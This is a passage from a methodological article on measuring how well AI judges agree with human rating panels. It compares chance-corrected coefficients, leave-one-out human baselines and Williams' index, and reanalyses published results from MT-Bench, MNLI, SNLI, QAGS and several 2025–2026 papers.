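Chance-corrected agreement also depends on whether the raters' verdict rates are pooled or kept separate. Suppose a panel's majority accepts 50 of 100 replies, and a lenient judge accepts those 50 and 30 more. Raw agreement is 0.70. Cohen's kappa, which uses separate rates, is 0.40. Scott's pi, which uses one pooled rate, is 0.34 because it treats the two raters as if they should accept at the same rate, so the judge's leniency counts as further disagreement. Wong and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa to compare different groups because such groups may well use the verdicts at different rates.

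An evaluator can still use these coefficients for judges by calculating one between people and another between the judge and people on the same items, then comparing the two. This does not require the judge to err as people do, and it avoids the arbitrary thresholds. In *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), two biologists and a judge checked whether machine-written descriptions of biological pathways contained the right input molecules for 27 reaction steps. Alpha was 0.93 between the biologists, but 0.41 and 0.49 between the judge and each of them. The judge therefore agreed with the biologists much less than they agreed with each other, though an alpha of 0.49 might look respectable alone. Pooling all three raters gave 0.61, which does not show which rater was the outlier.

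To find the cause of the gap, Dobrowolska and colleagues had to go through the disagreements with the biologists. The biologists were stricter when a description mentioned the parts of a molecular complex without naming the whole, while the judge was stricter when a description named one member of a protein family instead of the family. These are consistent differences in how they applied the criterion, which no chance correction could have identified.

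### Comparing one judge with a whole panel

The usual coefficients offer two ways to score a judge against a panel: reduce the panel to a majority label, or average the judge's agreement with each panelist. Vanbelle and Albert (2008), in *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*, also object that a majority label hides how close the vote was. The average has a different drawback, which is that no judge can reach 1 if the panelists disagree. Their coefficient keeps all the votes and changes the maximum:

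κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (*p*ₘ − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of individual votes that the judge matches, and *p*ₑ is the share it would match by chance, given its own verdict rate and the panel's. The new term, *p*ₘ, is the largest share that a judge could match with one verdict per item, which it would reach by siding with the majority on every item.

In the ten-reply example, judge A sides with the majority on every reply and matches 41 of the 50 votes, so *p*ₘ is 0.82 and A scores 1. Chance agreement is 0.5 for the other two judges. Judge B, with 36 matches, scores (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.69, and judge C, with 38, scores 0.81. C ranks above B on this measure but below B by kappa against the majority.

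The choice of scoring method can also change rankings in real data. Vanbelle and Albert scored 39 medical students against 11 experts on 34 deliberately unclear clinical cases. One student ranked 16th under a version of the new coefficient that gives partial credit, 10th when scored against the experts' most common answer, and 20th when scored only on cases where at least half the experts agreed. The last method discarded 12 of the 34 cases, whereas the new coefficient used them all.

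Like kappa, the coefficient works poorly on lopsided data. A judge that gives the same verdict on every item scores 0 unless the panel is unanimous, even if 49 of 50 votes match that verdict. *HPSCAN* (2023), in which people and algorithms look for clusters in scatterplots, rejects the coefficient for this reason and instead uses a measure that substitutes the algorithm for a panelist.

### Comparing two panels

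Several AI judges, or several runs of one judge, can also form a panel, so the natural comparison is then between two groups of verdicts. Wong and colleagues developed a coefficient for this, cross-kappa, using about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same videos with the same instructions.

Cross-kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Both are calculated from pairs of votes, one from each group. Observed disagreement uses only pairs on the same item, while expected disagreement uses all pairs, whether or not the items match. When each group has one vote per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

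If raters within each group often disagree, cross-kappa will be low even when the groups hold the same range of opinions. Normalized cross-kappa corrects for this by dividing cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal agreement coefficients.

| Emotion | Groups | Kappa within each group | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
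| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters within each city agreed reasonably well, but there was no detectable agreement between the cities. A judge that matched one panel would have failed against the other, so checking a judge against a single panel can be misleading. For awe, the low cross-kappa mostly reflects disagreement within each city, so the normalized figure is much higher. High normalized values need caution when the internal coefficients are very small. For contemplation, a cross-kappa of 0.07 between Mexico City and Budapest becomes 0.90 when divided by a number below 0.08, and a slight error in any of the three estimates could change the result a great deal.

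Cross-kappa for the invented judges is 0.63 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.52 for C. If each judge repeats its verdicts perfectly, its internal coefficient is 1. With the panel's Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 as the other internal coefficient, the normalized values are about 1.01, 0.70 and 0.83. These are close to the values from the coefficient for a single rater because both methods account for disagreement within the panel. Values can slightly exceed 1 because the normalization is approximate.

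*Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters* (Vanbelle and Albert, 2009) defines a stricter coefficient for two groups, which reaches 1 only if the same share of each group chooses each verdict on every item. Five identical runs of judge A would score 0.63 on it, compared with 1 when the judge counts as a single rater. The scores differ because a single rater can do no better than choose the majority side of a 3–2 split, whereas a group of five can match the split, which judge A's identical runs do not.

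### What the majority label leaves out

No correction for chance agreement can recover how divided the panel was once an evaluator has kept only the majority verdicts. Suppose the panel had reached the same verdicts on items 5, 6 and 7 by 5–0 instead of 3–2. Judge C would then have contradicted three unanimous votes, but its kappa against the majority would still be 0.40 and its AC1 would not change either, because the majority labels would be the same. Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient for a single rater, which uses the individual votes, would fall from 0.81 to 0.32. An evaluator can calculate this coefficient only if the dataset's creators have kept every panelist's vote.

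## Choosing the human baseline

A judge's agreement score means little without a human score calculated the same way. Judge C matched 38 of the panel's 50 votes, or 76 percent. That would be a poor result if two panelists gave the same verdict on 95 percent of the replies. In the ten-reply example they do so on only 70 percent, so judge C agrees with a panelist slightly more often than another panelist does.

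### Three ways to score the people

The simplest baseline is human–human agreement, which compares the panelists in pairs. It is 0.70 in the example.

An evaluator can also compare each panelist's vote with the majority vote of the whole panel. This gives 0.82, but part of that figure is circular because each panelist's own vote helps decide the majority. The effect is largest in small panels. If three people toss coins instead of reading the replies, each will match the majority 75 percent of the time, although any two will match each other only half the time.

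The leave-one-out comparison removes the circularity of scoring panelists against a majority that includes their own votes. The evaluator sets one panelist aside and checks whether that person's vote matches the majority of the other four. After repeating this for every panelist, the evaluator compares the AI judge's vote with the same four-vote majorities. A tie among the four votes counts as half a match.

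On a 4–1 item, each of the four panelists in the majority agrees with the others' 3–1 vote and scores 1, while the dissenter disagrees with their 4–0 vote and scores 0. The average is 0.8. On a 3–2 item, each of the three in the majority faces a 2–2 tie among the others and scores 0.5, while the two dissenters score 0, so the average is 0.3. With four unanimous items, three 4–1 items and three 3–2 items, the human score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.73.

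| Comparison | Panelists | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one panelist at a time | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| With the majority of all five | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| With the majority of four (leave-one-out) | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Judge C scores below the panelists only against the majority of all five, which includes each panelist's own vote and so favors them over the judge. The leave-one-out comparison still uses a majority label, so disagreeing with the majority on 3–2 items lowers C's score more than it would in a count of individual votes. B therefore scores higher than C in the leave-one-out comparison but lower when the evaluator compares the judges with one panelist at a time.

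The importance of matching the calculations is clearest when the "judge" is simply another person. Suppose 80 percent of people would give the same verdict on each item, five of them form a panel, and a sixth person from the same population takes the judge's place. The expected scores are:

| Comparison | Panelist | Sixth person |
|---|---|---|
| With one panelist at a time | 68% | 68% |
| With the majority of all five | 81% | 77% |
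| With the majority of four (leave-one-out) | 74% | 74% |

The sixth person is neither better nor worse than human, but only the comparisons with one panelist at a time and with the majority of four show this. An evaluator who compares the sixth person's 77 percent with the panelists' 68 percent will conclude that this person is better than human, while comparing it with 81 percent makes the person look worse.

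### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Even a fair comparison can put a judge above the human score. For a single item, let *p*_v be the share of people who would choose verdict *v*, and *p*_max the largest of these shares. Two people chosen independently both choose *v* with probability *p*_v², so they match with probability Σ *p*_v². A judge that always gives the most common verdict matches a randomly chosen person with probability *p*_max. Since no share is larger than *p*_max,

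Σ *p*_v² ≤ *p*_max × Σ *p*_v = *p*_max

A judge that always gives the most common verdict matches a person more often than two people match each other, unless everyone agrees or all the verdicts people choose are equally common. On an item that splits people 80–20, the judge matches a person 80 percent of the time, while two people match 68 percent of the time. Two people can differ because either of them departs from the most common verdict, but the judge never does, so it differs from a person only when that person departs from it.

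In the example, judge A always sides with the majority and reaches the limit of 0.82, while agreement between two panelists is 0.70. Putting the panel's vote shares directly into Σ *p*_v² gives 0.76 instead of 0.70 because it also pairs each panelist with themselves.

The limit of 0.82 applies to these five people's votes. A judge would probably match a new group less often, because the majority on a small panel partly depends on who happened to be on it. If the population split 60–40 on every item, the limit calculated from a panel of five would average 0.70, but no judge would match new people more than 60 percent of the time on average.

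Researchers often describe human–human agreement as a ceiling on machine performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this claim with simulations and found that a model could exceed human–human agreement, especially when the human labelers were noisy and differed in how they classified items. They also noted that many real systems had already done so.

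A judge that scores above human–human agreement is sometimes a better judge than people are, but not always. Suppose every item has a right answer, each panelist finds it with the same probability *h*, which is above one half, and everyone errs independently. A judge that is right with probability *a* then matches a panelist with probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). This exceeds human–human agreement only if the judge is more accurate than a panelist (*a* > *h*).

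However, the agreement score can't show whether those conditions hold. If 60 percent of people misread a reply because it quotes an insult, two people agree 52 percent of the time. A judge that makes the same mistake agrees with a person 60 percent of the time, while a judge that reads the reply correctly agrees only 40 percent of the time. If people disagree about a joke because their values differ, there may be no right answer. A judge that beats the human score on such items has only been better at picking the more popular side.

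A score above human–human agreement is not evidence that the judge reflects the panel's range of views. On an item where the panel splits 80–20, a judge that picked its verdict at random in those proportions would reproduce that range across repeated runs and match a person 68 percent of the time, the same rate as another person. To reach 80 percent, it would have to give the majority verdict every time.

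### Unequal comparisons in published studies

Many papers compare a judge's agreement with the majority vote to agreement between individual people. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which tests language models for historical revisionism, had five people rate 30 responses. Gwet's AC1 was 0.560 among the people and 0.724 between the majority vote of the AI judges and that of the people. The paper describes the judges as exceeding the human level of agreement and adds that the two confidence intervals do not overlap. But the lack of overlap does not support that claim, because one value measures agreement among individuals and the other measures agreement between two majority votes.

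The published figures are enough to estimate what a sixth person would have scored. The AI judges matched the human majority 86.2 percent of the time, with an AC1 of 0.724. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of 0.5, which fits two verdicts that were about equally common. Suppose each person had an 87 percent chance of giving the more common verdict on every response. Two people would then have an AC1 of 0.56, and a sixth person would match the majority of the other five about 86 percent of the time, with an AC1 of 0.72, almost exactly what the AI judges scored. The sixth person would score lower if the disagreements fell mainly on a few evenly divided responses, so the judges may have done better than a person would, but the paper's comparison can't settle this.

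*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes a similar comparison but also gives some of the figures needed to correct it. Its judges score submissions in three ways, and the paper checks them against labels combined from five experts. Cohen's kappa (weighted for the structure score) was as follows:

| Score | Judge with the combined label | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
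| Memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

The judge's scores fall within the human ranges, which the paper presents as reassuring. This result is weak because each range runs from the pair of experts who agreed least to the pair who agreed most, and comparing the judge with the experts' combined label should make agreement easier. On validity, the judge scored only as high as the pair who agreed least. The judge's kappas with each individual expert, which ran from 0.66 to 0.88, are better figures to compare with the human ranges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also compares its judge with individual annotators, reporting that the judge matched them 86.7 percent of the time and that they matched each other 88.9 percent of the time.

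The people and the judge should also work from the same information. The three coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* applied written instructions without discussing difficult cases, because discussion could have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study whose coders first labeled 20 texts and reconciled their answers. Practicing this way is a sensible way to get better labels, but it may raise human–human agreement and make a judge that had no such practice look worse by comparison.

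The baseline also depends on which people set it. In *Observational Equivalence*, crowd workers agreed with the trained coders much less than the language models did. A judge can therefore beat a baseline set by crowd workers and still only match trained coders, so evaluators should say which group they used.

### Williams' index

Williams' index, published in 1976, puts the judge's agreement and the panel's into a single number:

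Williams' index = (average agreement between the judge and each panelist) ÷ (average agreement between pairs of panelists)

Vanbelle and Albert describe data Williams presented from a program that checked laboratories' syphilis tests. The task was to compare one laboratory with three reference laboratories without first combining the three laboratories' results into one. Comparing an AI judge with a human panel is a similar task, with the judge in place of the laboratory under test and the panel in place of the reference laboratories.

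A value of 1 means the judge agrees with the panelists as often as they agree with each other. Judge A scores 0.82 ÷ 0.70 = 1.17, judge B 1.03 and judge C 1.09. All three are above 1, including judge B, which rejected a reply that every panelist accepted. Judge C again ranks above judge B because the index counts matches with individual panelists.

The index measures the judge and people in the same way, by how often each agrees with an individual person, but it has several weaknesses. Vanbelle and Albert object that it does not correct for chance agreement. Suppose 95 percent of people would accept each of a chatbot's replies. Two people then match 90.5 percent of the time, and a judge that accepts everything matches a person 95 percent of the time. That judge's index is 1.05, even though it would never reject a bad reply.

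They also object that the index does not measure how much the judge and the panel agree. A judge that matches panelists 60 percent of the time scores 1.2 if they match each other 50 percent of the time, and so does a judge that matches them 96 percent of the time if they match each other 80 percent. Values from different panels are also hard to compare. A judge that always sides with the majority scores 1 on a unanimous panel of five but 1.5 on one that splits 3–2 on every item, so more disagreement of this kind makes it easier for a judge to look better than the panelists.

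The index also averages over panelists, so close agreement with four can hide poor agreement with the fifth. Ronchetti, Jud and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*. To judge whether an algorithm could detect changes in the thickness of a layer of the eye as well as experts could, they required it to agree with each expert at least as often as the experts agreed among themselves.

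Ronchetti and colleagues also used a leave-one-out comparison. They averaged the measurements of all but one expert, then compared both the algorithm and the remaining expert with that average. For numerical scores like these, the average replaces the majority vote, so ties are no longer a problem.

With few items, an index slightly above or below 1 may be due to chance. *Automatic segmentation method of pelvic floor levator hiatus in ultrasound* therefore checks whether the index's 95 percent confidence interval contains 1. If it does, the data are compatible with equal agreement but do not prove it, since a small sample produces a wide interval. A formal test of whether a judge can replace a panelist needs a margin fixed in advance.

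### "Human-like" and "super-consistent" judges

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to classify judges by a human baseline. It tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each judge did the same task under two prompts, which presented the two answers in opposite orders, and its final score for each answer was the average of the two results.

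Han and colleagues first calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the average of the three annotators' scores. They required at least 0.80, and 36 judges passed. Since correlation ignores consistent harshness or leniency, they then calculated Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator. They averaged the three values and converted the result to a z-score:

*z* = (judge's average kappa − mean human–human kappa) ÷ standard deviation of the human–human kappas

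A judge with a z-score between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the judges that passed the correlation test, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. The four were Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813. Qwen3 30B, with a kappa of 0.780 and a z-score of −0.04, was the closest to the human average.

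This design avoids the usual mismatch because both sides of the comparison use agreement between individuals. However, the published numbers are inconsistent. Han and colleagues report a mean human–human kappa of 0.801, which should put a judge at 0.780 clearly below average, yet six judges with kappas under 0.801 have positive z-scores. The z-scores in the table imply a human mean of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. If the mean is 0.801 and the standard deviation is about right, the highest z-score is roughly 0.5 and no judge is super-consistent.

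The order of the judges is also inconsistent with the formula. GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel 34B (0.806 against 0.804) but a lower z-score (0.90 against 1.01), so it is labelled "human-like" and Bagel 34B "super-consistent", even though GPT-4.5 agreed more with people. The formula's baseline is only the annotators' agreement with each other, which should be the same for every judge. Han and colleagues say elsewhere that the baseline varies with the judge in the group, but their formula for it contains no term for the judge.

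Even with a correct baseline, the standard deviation would be an unreliable unit because it comes from only three pairs of annotators. Suppose their kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. A judge at 0.81 then has a z-score of 0.6 and counts as human-like. If the three kappas happen to be closer together, at 0.795, 0.800 and 0.805, the mean is the same, but the same judge has a z-score of 2.4 and counts as super-consistent.

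The cutoff of 1 is arbitrary too. Han and colleagues report that a cutoff of 0.5 would produce six super-consistent judges and a cutoff of 1.5 none. They take this as support for choosing 1, because 1 keeps both categories, but one could equally conclude that the data show no clear boundary between them.

The labels also go beyond what kappa can measure. "Super-consistent" suggests a judge that applies the same standard every time, but agreement with people does not test this. An evaluator would have to run the judge repeatedly on the same items or give it closely matched ones. Models that closely follow the annotators' prevailing view would be expected to score as these four judges did. Consistent with this, the four ranked first, second, third and fifth of the 54 on correlation with the annotators' average score.

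Calling a judge "human-like" is even harder to defend. In the ten-reply example, judge B matches panelists 72 percent of the time, closer than judge A or judge C to the 70 percent rate at which panelists match each other. That makes B the most human-like of the three by this measure, yet the one time it departs from the majority, it gives a verdict that no panelist gave. A judge can reach the human average by disagreeing where people disagree, or by following the majority on contested items and making mistakes on obvious ones. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to compare the items where the judge departs from the panel with the items where panelists disagree among themselves.

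Han and colleagues suggest that super-consistent judges may find the correct answer more reliably than individual annotators, or may ignore subtleties that cause people to disagree. They say their benchmark cannot show which explanation is right. The first is fairly plausible for this task, because a reference answer settles many cases and some of the annotators' disagreements must come from mistakes. It is less plausible for answers near the boundary between partial and full credit, where careful annotators could reasonably differ.

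Their advice about human-like judges is less cautious. They say these judges preserve natural variation in human judgment and may therefore suit content moderation and creative work. But a judge that returns one score per answer cannot preserve the variation in how people judge that answer, whatever its kappa.

Han and colleagues propose testing super-consistent judges on synthetic items with unambiguous answers, to see whether higher agreement goes with higher accuracy. This would be a useful check on the judges' competence, but it would not test how they handle contested items. For contested items, evaluators would also need to ask annotators who disagreed whether they had made a mistake or stood by their verdict.

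## Reported agreement rates, and what happens on split items

The best-known early test of an AI judge is MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues released in 2023 with human votes and GPT-4's verdicts on the same pairs of chatbot replies. Elangovan and colleagues later reanalyzed 126 of these comparisons, each with at least three human votes, from three pairs of chatbots. Voters could choose either reply or call a tie. Across the three pairs, GPT-4 matched the most common human verdict 70 percent of the time, while people matched it 78 percent of the time on average.

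On the same data, GPT-4 scored higher than people on Krippendorff's alpha, with 0.32, 0.54 and 0.27 on the three pairs compared with 0.24, 0.40 and 0.26 for people. The results conflict because the percentages favor people by counting each person's own vote in the majority, while the alphas favor GPT-4 by comparing only GPT-4 with the majority.

Other published rates have the same problem to varying degrees. The table includes QAGS, a collection of 953 items on whether a summary is factually consistent with its source.

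| Items | Judge | People per item | Judge compared with | Judge's score | People's score | Comparison favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 3–5 | Most common verdict | 70% | 78% | People |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 90 replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | Each person | 86.7% | 88.9% | Neither |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 180 replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | Each person | 82.2% | 86.7% | Neither |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | Majority | Kappa 0.82 | Range of kappas that includes 0.82 | Judge |
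| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 7 more reliable studies | 12 models | 3 | Each person | Alpha 0.47–0.64 | Alpha 0.61 | Neither |
| *Observational Equivalence*, 7 less reliable studies | 12 models | 3 | Each person | Alpha 0.29–0.44 | Alpha 0.28 | Neither |
| MNLI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | Majority | Alpha 0.72 | Alpha 0.70 | Judge |
| SNLI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | Majority | Alpha 0.63 | Alpha 0.68 | Judge |
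| QAGS | Llama 3 70B | 3 | Majority | Alpha 0.70 | Alpha 0.49 | Judge |

Tied votes have little effect on most of these figures. Comparing the judge with each person separately requires no combined label, and three votes on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority. On MT-Bench, "tie" is one of the possible verdicts, so GPT-4's choice of "tie" counts as agreement only when "tie" was also the most common human choice.

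### Comparisons on equal terms

*EUDAIMONIA* tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. In its first validation study, three pairs of annotators each labeled a different set of 30 replies, and the judge labeled all 90. The annotators agreed with each other on 88.9 percent of replies, and the judge agreed with them on 86.7 percent. The gap is too small to show a real difference, since the rates would have been equal if the annotators had disagreed on two more replies.

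The second study sampled 20 replies for each of the benchmark's nine rules to keep common rules from dominating the result. Two annotators again labeled each reply, and they agreed on 86.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with an annotator 82.2 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4 percent and GPT-5.4 71.7 percent. On the first set, the same three judges had scored 86.7, 86.7 and 81.1 percent.

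Agreement also varied by rule. Annotators agreed with each other 90 percent of the time on flattery, but no judge agreed with them more than 70 percent of the time. Annotators agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether the chatbot imitated casual human speech, while Opus and Gemini each agreed with them 82.5 percent of the time. Each rule had 20 replies, so one changed verdict moves the human rate by five points, and only the larger gaps deserve much attention.

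Opus also had an advantage over the other judges. The benchmark's creators revised the instructions until Opus's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule, and the annotators came from their research group. GPT-5.4 may have interpreted the same instructions differently without being a worse judge in general.

*Observational Equivalence* covers more tasks, with one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. Three doctoral students and 13 language models labeled 100 texts per study. The table leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did much worse than the others. In the more reliable studies, some of the remaining 12 models scored above the human figure and some below. In the other studies, they scored slightly or well above it. The students had no training or practice, so the paper cautions that a trained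 team would probably set a higher standard.

For MNLI, SNLI and QAGS, the published figures are detailed enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with one person. On a 4–1 item, for example, a judge that gives the majority verdict matches 80 percent of the panelists, and one that doesn't matches at most 20 percent. Adding up the items gives these approximate rates:

| Items | Judge with one person | Two people |
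|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74–77% | 80% |
| SNLI | 68–72% | 79% |
| QAGS | 82% | 77% |

Claude 3 Sonnet, which appeared to beat people on MNLI, therefore falls behind them, while Llama 3 70B keeps its lead on QAGS. Both models date from 2024, and Elangovan and colleagues reused prompts from earlier work for MNLI and SNLI without tuning them for each model. A newer judge with a better prompt might do better.

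In these comparisons, whether judges agree with people more than people agree with each other depends on how much the people agree. The judges scored lower than people did on MNLI, SNLI and both EUDAIMONIA sets, where chance-corrected agreement between people was 0.68 or higher. They scored higher on QAGS and the less reliable political science studies, where it was below 0.5. Judges that usually give the most common verdict would produce this pattern, since doing so is only a small advantage when nearly everyone gives that verdict. The tasks and judges differ too much to prove that explanation. A better test is to separate the items within a single task by how much people agree on them.

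### Separating items by panel agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for each level of human agreement. For Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, they grouped the items by how many of the five human raters chose the majority label.

| Raters who chose the majority label | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
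|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Over all items, the judge seems to match human performance, but it falls short of people on the unanimous items and appears far better than them on the most divided ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that uncertain labels create an illusion of overall similarity. They argue that a judge that really approximated the majority would agree with it almost perfectly when the people were unanimous. The judge falls even further short on unanimous SNLI items, where its alpha is 0.69.

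The judge's 89 percent is informative, but the human figure beside it is not, because selecting items on which all five raters agreed guarantees perfect human agreement, however careless the raters were. The human figures in the other rows also result from the sorting. On every 4–1 item, six of the ten pairs of raters agree. With three verdicts that are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, so alpha has to be about (0.60 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.40. The published figure is 0.39, and a different group of raters with the same number of 4–1 votes would have produced almost the same value.

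Elangovan and colleagues also use a simulation to show that a judge with no skill can look good on divided items. They made up two human labels for each item in a yes-or-no task and added a third label at random. When the two people disagree, the random label must match one of them. It agrees with each person half the time, however often they disagree. If they disagree on 70 percent of the items, they agree on only 30 percent, so the random labeler appears to beat them with its 50 percent.

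This warning is sound for groups of split items but applies less well to whole datasets. Two people labeling by coin toss would agree half the time, so they would rarely disagree on 70 percent of a large, unselected set. Selecting split items automatically produces such low agreement. On items 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-reply example, two panelists agree 40 percent of the time, while a coin toss matches a panelist 50 percent of the time. On the full MNLI dataset, where people's alpha is 0.70, a random labeler would score about zero, so it would be easy to tell from a competent rater.

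### A fairer test on clear items

The leave-one-out comparison solves the problem with the human baseline. The evaluator sets one panelist aside and selects items on which the other four agree, rather than items on which all five agree. The panelist who was set aside can then disagree with the others, as the judge can.

Setting aside one panelist at a time in the ten-reply example gives 50 combinations of reply and panelist. The other four panelists agree with each other in 23 of these, which include all 20 from the unanimous items and three in which the panelist set aside is the only dissenter on a 4–1 item. The panelist set aside matches the other four in 20 of the 23 (87 percent). Judge B matches them in 18 (78 percent) because it contradicts the whole panel on item 1, and judges A and C match them in all 23. The simpler method compares judge B's 75 percent on unanimous items with a human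 score of 100 percent, which makes the gap look almost three times as large.

The same calculation is possible for three of the real datasets:

| Items on which all the other panelists agree | Person matches them | Judge matches them |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 88% |
| SNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet | 91% | 80% |
| QAGS, Llama 3 70B | 85% | 91% |

On MNLI, the gap between the judge and people shrinks from 11 points to four. On SNLI it is still 11 points, so the judge was worse than a typical rater on items most people found clear. On QAGS, the judge agreed with two people who gave the same answer more often than the third person did, although it had appeared worse than people in the sorted results, with an alpha of 0.84 on unanimous items against their 1.00. However, the QAGS panels have only three people, and two matching votes are weaker evidence that an item is clear than four.

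Judge errors on unanimous items are still worth reading individually, because no panelist gave the judge's verdict. Some of the SNLI examples are plain mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B did not infer that three women walking by a building were traveling by foot. Others may reflect the conventions of the task. In one item, the text describes two women embracing and the statement describes men fighting outside a deli. All five raters called this a contradiction, but the model called it neutral, which is defensible if the two sentences describe different scenes. An evaluator could correct the second kind of error by explaining the convention in the prompt.

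A panel of two allows a limited version of this check. When two annotators give different answers to a yes-or-no question, any judge matches exactly one of them, so the item can't be used to tell which judge is better. In the first *EUDAIMONIA* study, the annotators agreed on 80 of the 90 replies, and the published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on 73 of those 80. In the second, the annotators agreed on 156 replies, and Opus contradicted them on 20, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25 and GPT-5.4 on 39. These counts separate the judges more clearly than their overall agreement rates, which include the split items.

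On MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched the majority on 40 of the 51 unanimous comparisons (78%) and 48 of the other 75 (64%). But when the comparison was between Claude and GPT-3.5, it did worse on the unanimous items, matching the majority on 8 of 14 (57%) compared with 17 of 22 (77%) on the rest. These two groups are so small that a few verdicts could account for the difference.

### Whether people and models disagree on the same texts

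*Observational Equivalence* uses a leave-one-out design to compare models on clear and ambiguous texts. It sets aside one of the three coders and calls a text clear if the other two agree and ambiguous if they don't. It then measures how often each model agrees with the coder set aside, and averages the results over the three choices of that coder.

| Studies | Models on clear texts | Models on ambiguous texts |
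|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 89% | 66% |
| Less reliable | 81% | 65% |

The paper's agreement rates for each study imply that the coder agreed with the other two about 92 percent of the time in the more reliable studies and 81 percent in the others. On clear texts, the average model was therefore about three points behind a person in the first group and level in the second, even with the weak Mistral 7B included.

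The ambiguous texts have no similar human baseline. When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third coder's answer is always the majority answer. The models matched that answer about two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. It would take a fourth coder to find out whether a person could do better.

The drop from 89 to 66 percent is still good evidence that some texts are harder to label than others. If every coder instead made random slips on 10 percent of texts, whatever their content, disagreements between two coders would be unrelated to the text, and the models would agree with the third coder equally often in both groups. The models also disagree more among themselves on texts that divide people. In the more reliable studies, two randomly drawn model verdicts differed with probability 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.25 where they were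 split.

The paper attributes this shared pattern to ambiguity in the texts and instructions. Some texts may instead have a right answer that is hard for both people and models to identify. An experiment supports the ambiguity explanation for at least one of the 14 studies. The researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. When everyone labeled the same texts again, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

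Some of that increase could have come from practice, or from difficult questions that the coders, who also wrote the paper, settled while revising the rules. The models had neither advantage, and several of them still reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, so the new wording itself must have helped. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

The paper recommends running several models and having people review the texts they disagree on. This would take less time than reviewing random texts, but it would miss mistakes that the models share. On the flattery rule in *EUDAIMONIA*, for example, the three judges agreed well with each other (kappa 0.68 to 0.82), as did the annotators (0.76), but kappa between judges and annotators was only 0.33 to 0.44. The human figures come from just 20 replies, but they suggest that the judges all applied a standard for excessive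 praise that differed from the annotators'. Disagreement among the judges would not have revealed this problem, so people should also review some texts chosen at random.

### Different patterns on other tasks

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that AI judges did better on items where people agreed. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Models wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five annotators rated each version on how closely it matched the original in content and style and on whether it was a reasonable continuation. Average kappa between the annotators was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

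| Annotators who gave the most common score | People | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Five | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The human column appears to give the share of annotators who chose the most common score, so it again follows from how the items were sorted. The yes-or-no judge scores higher than the human column except on unanimous items, much as Claude 3 Sonnet did on MNLI. The five-point judge scores lower in every row. Matching one of five scores is harder than matching one of two, so the difference between the judges is weak evidence of which prompt is better. The low score of 0.63 on unanimous items is more worrying, because disagreement among annotators can't explain it.

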